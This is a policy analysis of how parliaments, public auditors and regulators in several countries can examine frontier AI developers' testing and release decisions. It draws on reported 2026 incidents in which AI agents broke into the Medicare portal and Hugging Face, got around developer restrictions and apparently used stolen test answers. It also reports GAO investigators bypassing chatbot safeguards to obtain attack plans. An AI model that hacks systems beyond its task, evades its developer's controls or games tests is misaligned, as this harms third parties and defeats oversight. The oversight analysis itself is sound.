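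Select committees can choose from the widest range of subjects but have the weakest enforcement powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the committee's powers, which include requiring documents and examining witnesses. Committees usually start by inviting witnesses, as the business committee did when it asked Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October. If a company refuses a formal order, the House of Commons can find it in contempt, but the House last fined anyone in 1666. It also can't compel a witness who stays abroad. In 2018, a committee obtained internal Facebook documents from an American businessman because he was visiting London. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, declined to appear and suffered no penalty.

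Committees can also question ministers. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The minister can explain the government's policy, but can tell MPs only what OpenAI has told the government or the public about its decisions.

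Developers can be much more open with evaluators they have chosen than with MPs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators desks and access badges, let them see the company's training and safety procedures, and allow them to publish key findings without its editorial control, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a partly redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The business committee's chair asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

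The chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The request was a reasonable compromise, since Anthropic had objected to publication and the committee was no longer asking to publish. If the company refuses again, the committee could make a formal order. Anthropic has a head of its UK and Ireland business, so someone in the country could receive it.

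### Ministers' plans

Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, Narayan told Parliament that the country couldn't rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own technology.

The most concrete plan is to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The changes would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and the proper review of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A power to review incidents could become a power to audit the decisions behind them. But Narayan described the bill's purpose as protecting essential services, so it might require a hospital to report an attack by an AI agent without requiring the developer to explain the test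 that caused it.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put more emphasis on an international agreement. He wants countries to accept, among other principles, that independent experts can check whether developers are managing their risks. For now, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* only asks the companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on early access to models and help set requirements for private firms that check AI systems in critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service would certify firms that meet those requirements. Certification would make it easier to find a competent auditor, but it wouldn't require developers to accept an audit.

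### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Australia had no law on frontier developers either when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's websites. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

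| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
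| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, California time.

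OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government about the breach, including about four weeks after its own security team had recorded it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

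According to the email, the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Services Australia could confirm the vulnerability by testing its own portal, but it couldn't find out for itself what instructions the agent had received, whether anyone at OpenAI had seen an alert in June, or who had decided in August to wait. OpenAI chose what to include in the briefing and supporting evidence it offered.

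Australia's parliament was in the same position. The public learned of the delays in Canberra because a minister released the government's emails and text messages at a senator's request. Parliament had no comparable way to get the messages of OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the inquiry and sent Kwon instead.

Even with a legal right to OpenAI's files, investigators would have struggled to search them. The week before the hearing, the company said that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips and spending more than $500,000 a day. It had already notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Few governments could repeat that search, so an auditor would have to sample the records or check how OpenAI had searched them.

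OpenAI says it has become faster at detecting and reporting hacks. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it now monitors models in real time during training, and it told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. A faster warning helps a victim fix the vulnerability, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether OpenAI should have run the test with an internet connection.

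### Australia's plans for a regulator

On 12 October, the committee running the inquiry sent its early advice to Albanese. It recommended putting independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also proposed requiring companies that want to train models in Australia to give the country's security agencies early access to new models. This condition would not apply to a company that trains its models elsewhere, and the Medicare breach shows that such a company can still cause harm in Australia.

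The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would introduce mandatory "Australian AI Standards" for frontier developers operating in the country. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce the rules. The committee's final report then made 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee envisages evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, and suggests using the international network of AI safety institutes for developers that train abroad.

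This suggestion addresses the biggest practical problem, because an evaluator inside OpenAI's offices in California could see things that officials in Canberra can't. But it relies on partners whose own access isn't guaranteed. The American institute in the network tests models under voluntary agreements, and the British one had just gone 17 days without new models.

The committee also wants to stop regulators from using the information in a company's mandatory incident reports to penalise it, which would give companies less reason to write vague reports. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found, but they may have to find other evidence for facts the company has already admitted in a report.

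None of this is law yet. In October, the government aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. By the start of December, Information Age expected the government to introduce it in 2027.

### South Korea's power to investigate

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of their largest AI systems throughout each system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. Because the duty covers a system's whole life, it could reach decisions about training and testing that a law covering only releases would miss.

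The government's enforcement decree applies these duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, almost the same threshold that California, New York and Illinois use. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology, and its risks must be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Officials said in January that no existing model met all of the conditions. A company has more room to dispute how serious its risks are than how many computing operations it used.

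Article 40 lets the ministry investigate when it discovers or suspects a violation of these safety duties, or receives a report or complaint of one. It can require the company to submit documents, or send officials into its offices to examine books, records and other material. This power of entry goes beyond what the European Commission has over models, but the article does not expressly let the ministry question staff.

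The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. To investigate the Hugging Face break-in, the ministry would first have had to argue that OpenAI's research model met the decree's conditions, and OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used. The ministry could then have asked for the June alert and the records of the restart on 7 July, as evidence of how OpenAI monitors and responds to incidents. Officials could have entered OpenAI's office in Seoul, but the people who approved the restart probably worked in California.

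The penalties are the weakest part of the law. The Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for only three things: failing to tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. It doesn't allow fines for refusing to hand over documents. To fine a company that refused, the ministry would first have to establish a violation from other evidence, order the company to correct it, and wait for the company to disobey.

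The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which runs until January 2027. Until then, it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations, so a break-in at an American company that killed nobody would probably not qualify.

### China's power to inspect

China's main rules on generative AI are interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with official inspections. Providers must explain the source, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules, and how their algorithms work, and must give inspectors the technical and data support they need. If a provider breaks the measures and refuses to correct the problem, officials can suspend its service.

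The article's list of things to explain is open-ended, so an inspector could ask why a company thought a model was safe to release. But the measures set few standards for judging the answer, except on content. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out illegal material. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

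A 2024 technical standard shows that the assessment mainly tests whether a model's answers are acceptable. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. When its assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The test would reveal very little about whether the model might escape from a closed environment and attack another company.

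China's later rules have mostly added to the duties on content. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated material. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it doesn't create a separate inspection of safety decisions. A national AI safety framework published in September 2025 discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but companies don't have to follow it.

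Chinese officials have stronger powers when they suspect that a company has broken the law. Under enforcement rules from 2023, the cyberspace authorities can question the people involved, inspect premises and copy electronic records. If a research model at a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek broke into another company's systems, the authorities or the police could probably find out who had restarted the test. But they would be looking for a breach of cybersecurity law and would not need to decide whether the restart was reasonable on the evidence available.

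China's research ethics rules come closer to reviewing the safety decision itself. Since December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up an ethics committee to review it. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. These reviews take place before the research begins, so they could produce a record of why a company thought a dangerous project was acceptable. However, the company appoints the committee that does the first review, and a project to improve a model's general abilities may never be classed as needing the second.

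## Finding out what public auditors can reach, and how a programme's classification narrows it

Public auditors audit government, so they can examine an agency that tests AI models, a contract to buy one, or a research grant to the company that built it. They can't normally examine a company's decision to release a model it built with its own money. A public auditor could look into OpenAI's decision to resume its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026 only if the evaluations were part of a government programme or an official had a duty to supervise them.

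How officials classify a programme can further reduce an auditor's access. They may make the programme secret, buy the work under a type of agreement with weaker audit rights, or give it a military purpose that takes it outside a civilian law. Each of these can apply without the others, so a fully public contract can still have a weak audit clause.

### Access rights in the United States

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, can evaluate any federal programme on the office's own initiative, and must do so if either chamber or a committee with jurisdiction asks. A single committee could therefore have GAO audit CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

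Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their duties, activities and finances. If an agency holds back a record, the Comptroller General can send its head a written request, which the head has 20 days to answer. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the president and Congress, and sue after another 20 days. The president or the budget director can block the lawsuit by certifying that the record is of a kind that agencies may keep from the public, such as internal advice, and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's operations.

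GAO has much less power over private companies. It can subpoena a company's records only if a law or an agreement with the company gives it access to them. A committee's request alone wouldn't allow GAO to subpoena OpenAI's messages about the July restart.

Congress can widen this access when it provides funding. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it let GAO see records and interview staff at private entities that received federal aid, according to the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers*. A similar condition on federal support for AI developers would help an auditor, but only with developers that accepted the support.

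Inspectors general work inside individual agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives them timely access to all of the agency's records on the programmes they oversee, unless an Act of Congress expressly limits an inspector general's access. They can also subpoena documents from private companies when their work requires it, and a court can enforce the subpoena. Unlike GAO, they don't need an existing right to the company's records.

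Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Defense Department's inspector general can also subpoena witnesses after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. If OpenAI's July tests had been part of a Defense Department project, this inspector general could have questioned the person who approved the restart. But inspectors general face some risk of dismissal. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

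The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General oversees all of the department's programmes, including work under contracts and grants (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). It could examine the disputed evidence behind the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, but that the results had little influence on the decision. The inspector general could obtain those results and find out who had read them. GAO could do the same, because the confidentiality rules in export-control law don't let officials withhold information from Congress or GAO. Either audit would examine the government's decision to stop the model and cover Anthropic's decision to release it only in passing.

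### Access rights in the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union

The UK's public auditor is the Comptroller and Auditor General, who leads the National Audit Office. The office audits the accounts of public bodies and reports on whether they spent public money well, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). For these value-for-money studies, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the auditor access to documents that the public body holds or controls, and to explanations from whoever holds them. The auditor may not question the merits of the government's policy objectives. For audits of accounts, a 2003 order extends access to some documents held by contractors and grant recipients.

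These rights would let the office read the AI Security Institute's records of its tests on OpenAI's models. The office could read OpenAI's internal records of a release decision only if OpenAI had given the institute copies.

Australia's Auditor-General has a broader power on paper. The Auditor-General Act 1997 allows the Auditor-General to direct any person to provide information, produce documents or give evidence for an audit, even if that person doesn't work for the government or receive its money. In an audit of how Services Australia handled the Medicare breach, the Auditor-General could try to make OpenAI staff in Australia explain when the company had learned of the hack. Enforcing such a direction in California would be much harder, and the audit would still have to be about Services Australia.

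The European Court of Auditors checks the EU's spending. Article 287 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it examine records at EU institutions and visit any company that receives payments from the EU budget. It could audit whether the AI Office has enough staff to evaluate models. It could visit a developer such as Mistral only if the company received EU money, such as a grant, and the visit would be to check how the company had used that money.

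### Who has audited the testers

No public auditor appears to have published an audit of how a government body tests or regulates frontier models. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) lists no project on CAISI in its *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026). It has recently audited semiconductor funding at CAISI's parent institute, but its latest published reports don't cover CAISI either.

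The office can handle technical subjects. In June it found that the same institute lacked sustainable processes for managing the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws (Smith, 2026, *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*). CAISI's small size may explain the lack of an audit. Its $10 million budget is about 0.09% of the department's $11 billion, so auditors looking for wasted money would probably not single it out. But the office also considers requests from Congress and can add projects during the year.

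In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports. The Commerce inspector general could compare drafts with final reports and read the messages between officials to check whether the White House had altered any findings.

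Auditors would find it harder to follow those messages into the White House, which has no inspector general. GAO can review White House offices but can't count on their cooperation. For a 2025 review of the government's own AI requirements, officials at the White House budget and science offices declined to meet GAO's auditors, although the science office sent written comments. If decisions about testing move from CAISI to the White House, they will become harder to audit.

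The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science department, DSIT, which reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page lists a financial audit of the department's latest accounts, published in July 2026. A financial audit can show whether the department recorded its spending properly, but not whether the institute's tests were good. A value-for-money study could examine the tests, including how the institute prepared for a July 2026 test in which a model acted against people outside the test.

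Auditors have had less time to examine the EU's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers over models only in August 2026. The European Commission's *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026) lists 29 audits from 2025, none with a title that mentions the AI Office. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had failed to speed up investment in AI, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. That audit was mainly about helping Europe's AI industry catch up. The court's *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030* includes a goal of improving how it audits AI-based projects and systems, which the court would need to do before it could judge the AI Office's technical work.

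GAO has gone furthest towards checking the developers themselves. In spring 2026, its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The investigators tried to plan a bombing with two of the models and an attack on the electrical grid with the other two. All four models' safeguards intervened at times, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got round these safeguards and obtained usable information from every model in less than 12 hours. Outside experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate.

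GAO needed no special access for its tests, because it used products available to anyone. It also ran very few trials. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the results couldn't support comparisons between companies. The tests showed that the safeguards could fail, but not why each company had thought they were good enough for release.

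### Secrecy and the power to stop an audit

Classification doesn't automatically prevent public auditors from seeing a record. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) must protect a record as strictly as the agency that supplied it does, and GAO staff face the same penalties for leaking it as that agency's staff. Auditors can give Congress a classified report and publish a shorter version. They are more constrained when an official has the power to stop the audit.

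An agency's head generally may not prevent its inspector general from carrying out an audit, but the Defense Secretary can in some cases. If an audit requires information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security, the secretary can forbid the inspector general to start or finish the audit, see the information or issue a subpoena. The secretary must first decide that this is necessary to preserve national security.

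The secretary can't legally hide the ban from Congress. The inspector general must report it to several committees within 30 days, and the secretary must send them the reasons within another 30. But the committees can't lift the ban themselves, so they would have to pressure the secretary or get a law passed.

Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury Secretary has a similar power to stop an audit on national security grounds, and so does the Homeland Security Secretary, under the Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. The Commerce Secretary, whose department's inspector general covers CAISI's tests, doesn't. This matters because President Trump ordered a new testing programme in June 2026, and the order in the Federal Register put the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department, which it calls the Department of War, in charge of setting it up. All three departments have secretaries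 who can stop such an audit, and they only had to consult Commerce about the programme.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models the programme covers, is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. Giving the NSA this role is reasonable on technical grounds, because it has far more experience of hacking than most civilian agencies, but it brings the decision closer to the special rules for intelligence.

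Under those rules, GAO can't sue for or subpoena records about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, though it may still ask for them. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies are generally to cooperate with GAO, but to leave review of their core work, such as collecting and analysing intelligence, to the congressional intelligence committees. Measuring how well an American company's model can hack isn't obviously foreign intelligence. If the president designated it as such, GAO could object but would have no quick way to get the records.

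The Defense Department can restrict information further by creating a special access programme. Even people with a top-secret clearance need separate approval for each of these programmes. Under section 119 of title 10 of the US Code, the department must report on them to the armed services and appropriations committees every year, and must notify the committees 30 days before it starts a new one. If the secretary decides that sharing some of this information with the full committees would harm national security, the department can limit it to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Nothing public suggests that the June testing programme has this status, but a committee should ask whether it does.

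Governments can also let an audit go ahead but censor the report. Australia's Attorney-General can forbid the Auditor-General from publishing information on grounds such as security or defence. In 2018 the Attorney-General used this power to remove parts of an audit report on army vehicles bought from Thales.

### Following a $200 million prototype agreement

Auditors can reach a developer most directly through government purchases. GAO already audits how agencies buy AI, and its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from past purchases. GAO's access to the seller's own records depends on the type of agreement.

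In 2025, the Defense Department signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Unlike ordinary procurement contracts, prototype agreements are exempt from many procurement rules. They are meant to attract companies that don't usually work for the military.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires an agreement that provides for more than $5 million in total payments to let GAO examine the records of the company and anyone else who takes part in the work. The 2025 agreements each have a ceiling of $200 million, 40 times the threshold. The department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it announced that award, but the threshold depends on the total payments the agreement provides for, so the $200 million ceiling probably counts even if the department spends much less.

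GAO could still have limited access or none, for four reasons:

- **No recent audit clause.** The requirement doesn't apply to a company, or a part of one, that made no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year.
- **Only similar agreements.** If the company's only government agreements in that year were cooperative agreements or flexible agreements like this one, GAO can see only the types of record that their audit clauses covered.
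- **A waiver.** The head of the contracting office can waive the requirement in the public interest, but must first send Congress and GAO the reasons.
- **Time.** GAO's right ends three years after the final payment.

OpenAI signed its agreement through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector. If the subsidiary had no earlier agreement with an audit clause, the company could argue that GAO has no right to its records, even if another part of OpenAI had given the government audit access. To determine whether it has that right, GAO would need the agreement itself, a list of OpenAI's other government agreements from the preceding 12 months, and any waiver notice. GAO's access lasts three years from the final payment. If the department made that payment in July 2026, when it expected the work to finish, access would end in July 2029. The three years run from the final payment even if the department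 cancels an agreement early, which could matter for Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon.

Even without the clause, GAO can get some evidence that the department has to create. For a prototype project expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, a senior contracting official must state in writing that the agreement meets the law's conditions and is essential to the project's success. That statement and any test results the developer has delivered are agency records. The department must also give the congressional defence committees 30 days' notice of a prototype project above $500 million, so it didn't have to notify them at $200 million.

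The department could have bought the same work in other ways, with different consequences for GAO:

| Type of purchase | When GAO gets access | What GAO can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiated contract | Above a threshold far below $200 million | Records directly related to the contract and, in many cases, current employees | Contracts for commercial products may leave out interviews |
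| Prototype agreement | Above $5 million | Records of the company and others doing the work | The exceptions above |
| Research grant | Under the grant's terms | Records relevant to the grant, and staff who can explain them | Agencies may choose whether to apply the standard rules to companies |
| Major acquisition programme | Through the programme's contracts | The same records as under those contracts, and the programme's overall cost and progress | $200 million would normally be too small, and the legal definition leaves out "highly sensitive classified" programmes |

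Under an ordinary contract, OpenAI couldn't have avoided a GAO audit by being new to government work. But it would have had a stronger argument for withholding some records as irrelevant. In *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983), a case about fixed-price contracts for medicines, the Supreme Court let GAO see records of Merck's direct manufacturing costs but not most of its records on research, marketing and administration. A developer could use this ruling to resist a request for its internal safety research.

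The law on prototype agreements refers to "the records of any party" and doesn't limit them to records directly related to the agreement. So if no exception applies, a prototype agreement might give GAO access to more records than an ordinary contract would. OpenAI would presumably argue that the clause was meant to cover only the work the government paid for. Congress could settle the question by listing the records that an audit of an AI purchase should cover, such as safety tests of the models supplied.

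Neither type of contract would clearly give GAO the records of the restart on 7 July. OpenAI has described the research model as an internal prototype, and nothing it has published connects the tests with its Defense Department work. GAO would have a better argument if the department's project had used the same models or test environment.

The Defense Department's inspector general would depend less on the contract's wording, because the law gives that office power to subpoena documents and witnesses. It would still have to connect the restart to a department programme. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI has also signed a contract to provide AI services on the department's classified systems. The secretary could block an audit of that work even if the inspector general had a clear legal right to the company's records.

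A successful prototype can lead to a larger purchase without a new competition, so an auditor should check which type of agreement comes next. The department may use an ordinary contract, another flexible agreement or a procedure of its own for the follow-on work. If it expects to spend more than $100 million, it must notify the defence committees when it makes the award. A second $200 million award to OpenAI could therefore prompt a notice to Congress, which the first did not.

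### Military purposes in European law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. It depends on a system's purpose rather than its secrecy, so an unclassified translation tool made only for soldiers is outside the Act, and a classified tool for a civilian ministry may be inside it.

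The word "exclusively" limits when companies can use the exclusion. Under a recital in the Act, a system with both military and civilian purposes remains covered. If a company makes a system for an army and later wants to offer it to hospitals, it must first make the system comply with the Act.

The exclusion also refers to AI systems and doesn't mention the general-purpose models they are built on. Suppose OpenAI made a planning tool for a European army using a model it also sold to the public through ChatGPT. The AI Office would have no authority over the planning tool, but it could still investigate the model. A model built for one army and never offered to anyone else would be a harder case. The company could argue it had never placed the model on the market, and the army's government could add that, under the same article, national security remains its own responsibility.

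National audit offices could still examine what their defence ministries had bought, and in most cases the AI Act's exclusion wouldn't affect their right to do so. But they would check the purchase against procurement rules and the ministry's own requirements. They might have no safety standard to apply unless the contract required the developer to assess the model's risks.

### Who could review the June 2026 testing programme

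The administration has good reasons to keep parts of the June programme secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. Detailed results could show criminals which models to use and which kinds of attack to try. GAO followed the same reasoning in its own covert tests when it withheld its prompts and didn't reveal which company's model had produced which plan.

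But officials can also use secrecy to hide favouritism when they help choose which partners get a model early. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration could secretly give the Republican Party access before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. This case is hypothetical, but without published rules or a list of partners, outsiders could not rule it out.

The standard may also be poor. Hyperdimensional doubted in June that the administration had enough technical experts to write a good one quickly, and thought it might never be public. Independent researchers often find mistakes in published AI tests, but they couldn't correct the standard if it were kept secret.

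The best answer is to let people with security clearances review the secret parts. Several bodies could already do this:

- GAO could review the programme at a committee's request, unless the president designated it as an intelligence activity and the agencies refused to cooperate.
- The inspectors general of the Defense Department, the Treasury and Homeland Security could each review their own department's part, unless their secretary stopped them. The NSA also has its own inspector general.
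- The House and Senate intelligence committees could review the NSA's role, since the law requires the president to keep them informed of intelligence activities.
- The armed services, homeland security and appropriations committees could question the departments they oversee and threaten to cut the programme's funding.

The Senate's homeland security committee may be the most likely to act. Its incoming chair, Maggie Hassan, asked for GAO's covert tests and has promised that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress will cover AI risks. Hassan could also ask GAO to audit the June programme, because the committee oversees one of the three departments in charge of it.

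Reviewers may need help from someone inside to know what to ask for. Under section 416 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, NSA employees can report an "urgent concern" to the Defense Department's inspector general, which gives them a protected route to Congress. The law covers serious problems and abuses in intelligence activities, but not disagreements over policy. An analyst could probably use it to report a belief that officials had ignored a test result to help a particular company, but probably not to complain that the threshold was too high.

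An auditor with security clearance should first check whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company. They would take a sample of models and compare their test results with the NSA's decisions and with how long each developer waited. The auditor could then publish the number of models tested, the number above the threshold and any unexplained differences in treatment, without revealing any test questions.

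This would give the public much more information about the government's decisions than it has now. It would reveal less about the developers' decisions, because the programme's files contain only what the companies chose to submit and what officials found by testing it. OpenAI's research model might not appear in those files.

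## Testing whether a label such as research puts a decision out of reach

OpenAI first called the stronger of the models that broke into Hugging Face a "pre-release model", then an internal research prototype. The difference matters because many legal duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and a prototype may never be marketed.

Such a label needn't be dishonest. Developers do study models that they will never sell, and legislators exempt research so that scientists don't need a lawyer for every experiment. But an official who meets the label should check whether the law gives it any effect. Four questions help:

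1. **Which verb does the duty depend on?** A law may apply when a company develops, deploys, places on the market, puts into service, offers to the public or internally uses a model. If the company has done what the verb describes, its name for the model may not matter.
2. **Who decides what the purpose was?** The law may accept the developer's word, or it may look at what the developer did.
3. **What happens when purposes are mixed?** An exemption for a "sole" purpose is much narrower than one for a "primary" purpose.
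4. **Which duties apply regardless?** Even when an exemption holds, it may cover only one duty.

### How a court tested "scientific research"

In a case about whaling, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether a programme was for research. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", exempt from the convention's other limits. Japan relied on this for an Antarctic programme that planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia sued, arguing that the programme was really commercial whaling.

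In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. It held that the purpose of a programme can't depend simply on how the government issuing the permits sees it. The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. It accepted that the programme broadly involved research, but Japan failed the test of reasonableness:

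- It had barely studied whether it could learn the same things without killing whales.
- It hadn't properly explained how it chose its sample sizes.
- It had killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, yet had not revised a plan that supposedly needed far more.
- It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, after killing about 3,600 minke whales.

The court didn't have to decide whether Japanese officials were sincere. It also accepted that a research programme can serve other goals and that the meat can be sold, as long as the research aims alone justify the programme's design.

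The judgment interprets a treaty and doesn't bind anyone who enforces AI law, but an official could use its method. The official could ask OpenAI what it wanted to learn from the research model, why the experiment needed a model of that size with its safeguards off, and whether staff also used the model for ordinary work. Plans written before the break-in would be better evidence than a description published after it.

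Winning such an argument may not stop the activity. Japan started a new whaling programme with a smaller quota the year after the judgment, and in 2019 it left the whaling commission and resumed commercial whaling. A developer that loses an argument over one label can also redesign its project to fit another.

### What counts as deploying in California

California requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model. The text of SB 53 in AGORA excludes from that term access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model.

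Under SB 53, a company that lends an unreleased model to a testing institute has not deployed it. Suppose the company instead gives the model to 50 banks, which use it to find flaws in their own software and send back comments. The company has probably deployed it, because the banks mainly want to use the model, even though their comments help the developer. A court would probably look at the contracts, the payments and what the banks did with the model to determine the developer's primary purpose, since SB 53 doesn't leave that decision to the developer.

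This exclusion does not affect the research model in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had not made that model available to any third party.

Other duties in SB 53 do apply to models that stay inside a company. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". OpenAI could argue that testing a model is part of developing it, not "use". The definition of catastrophic risk gives this argument some support because it lists development, storage, use and deployment separately. But the same list means that a catastrophic risk can arise from development, so OpenAI still couldn't mislead the public about such a risk while the model was in testing. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the company's response to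 critical safety incidents.

### Whether the break-in was a reportable incident

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to California. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Politico also considered the incident outside the law. Arnold and Llerena think the answer is uncertain, and the law's text supports them.

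SB 53 defines four types of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, and nobody has reported any from the break-in. Without such harm, the break-in can qualify only under the fourth type, which requires a frontier model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

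The model must first be a frontier model, and officials would have to ask OpenAI for the computing figure that settles this.

Deception is harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI, because they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they also suggest that the models may have been using every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything.

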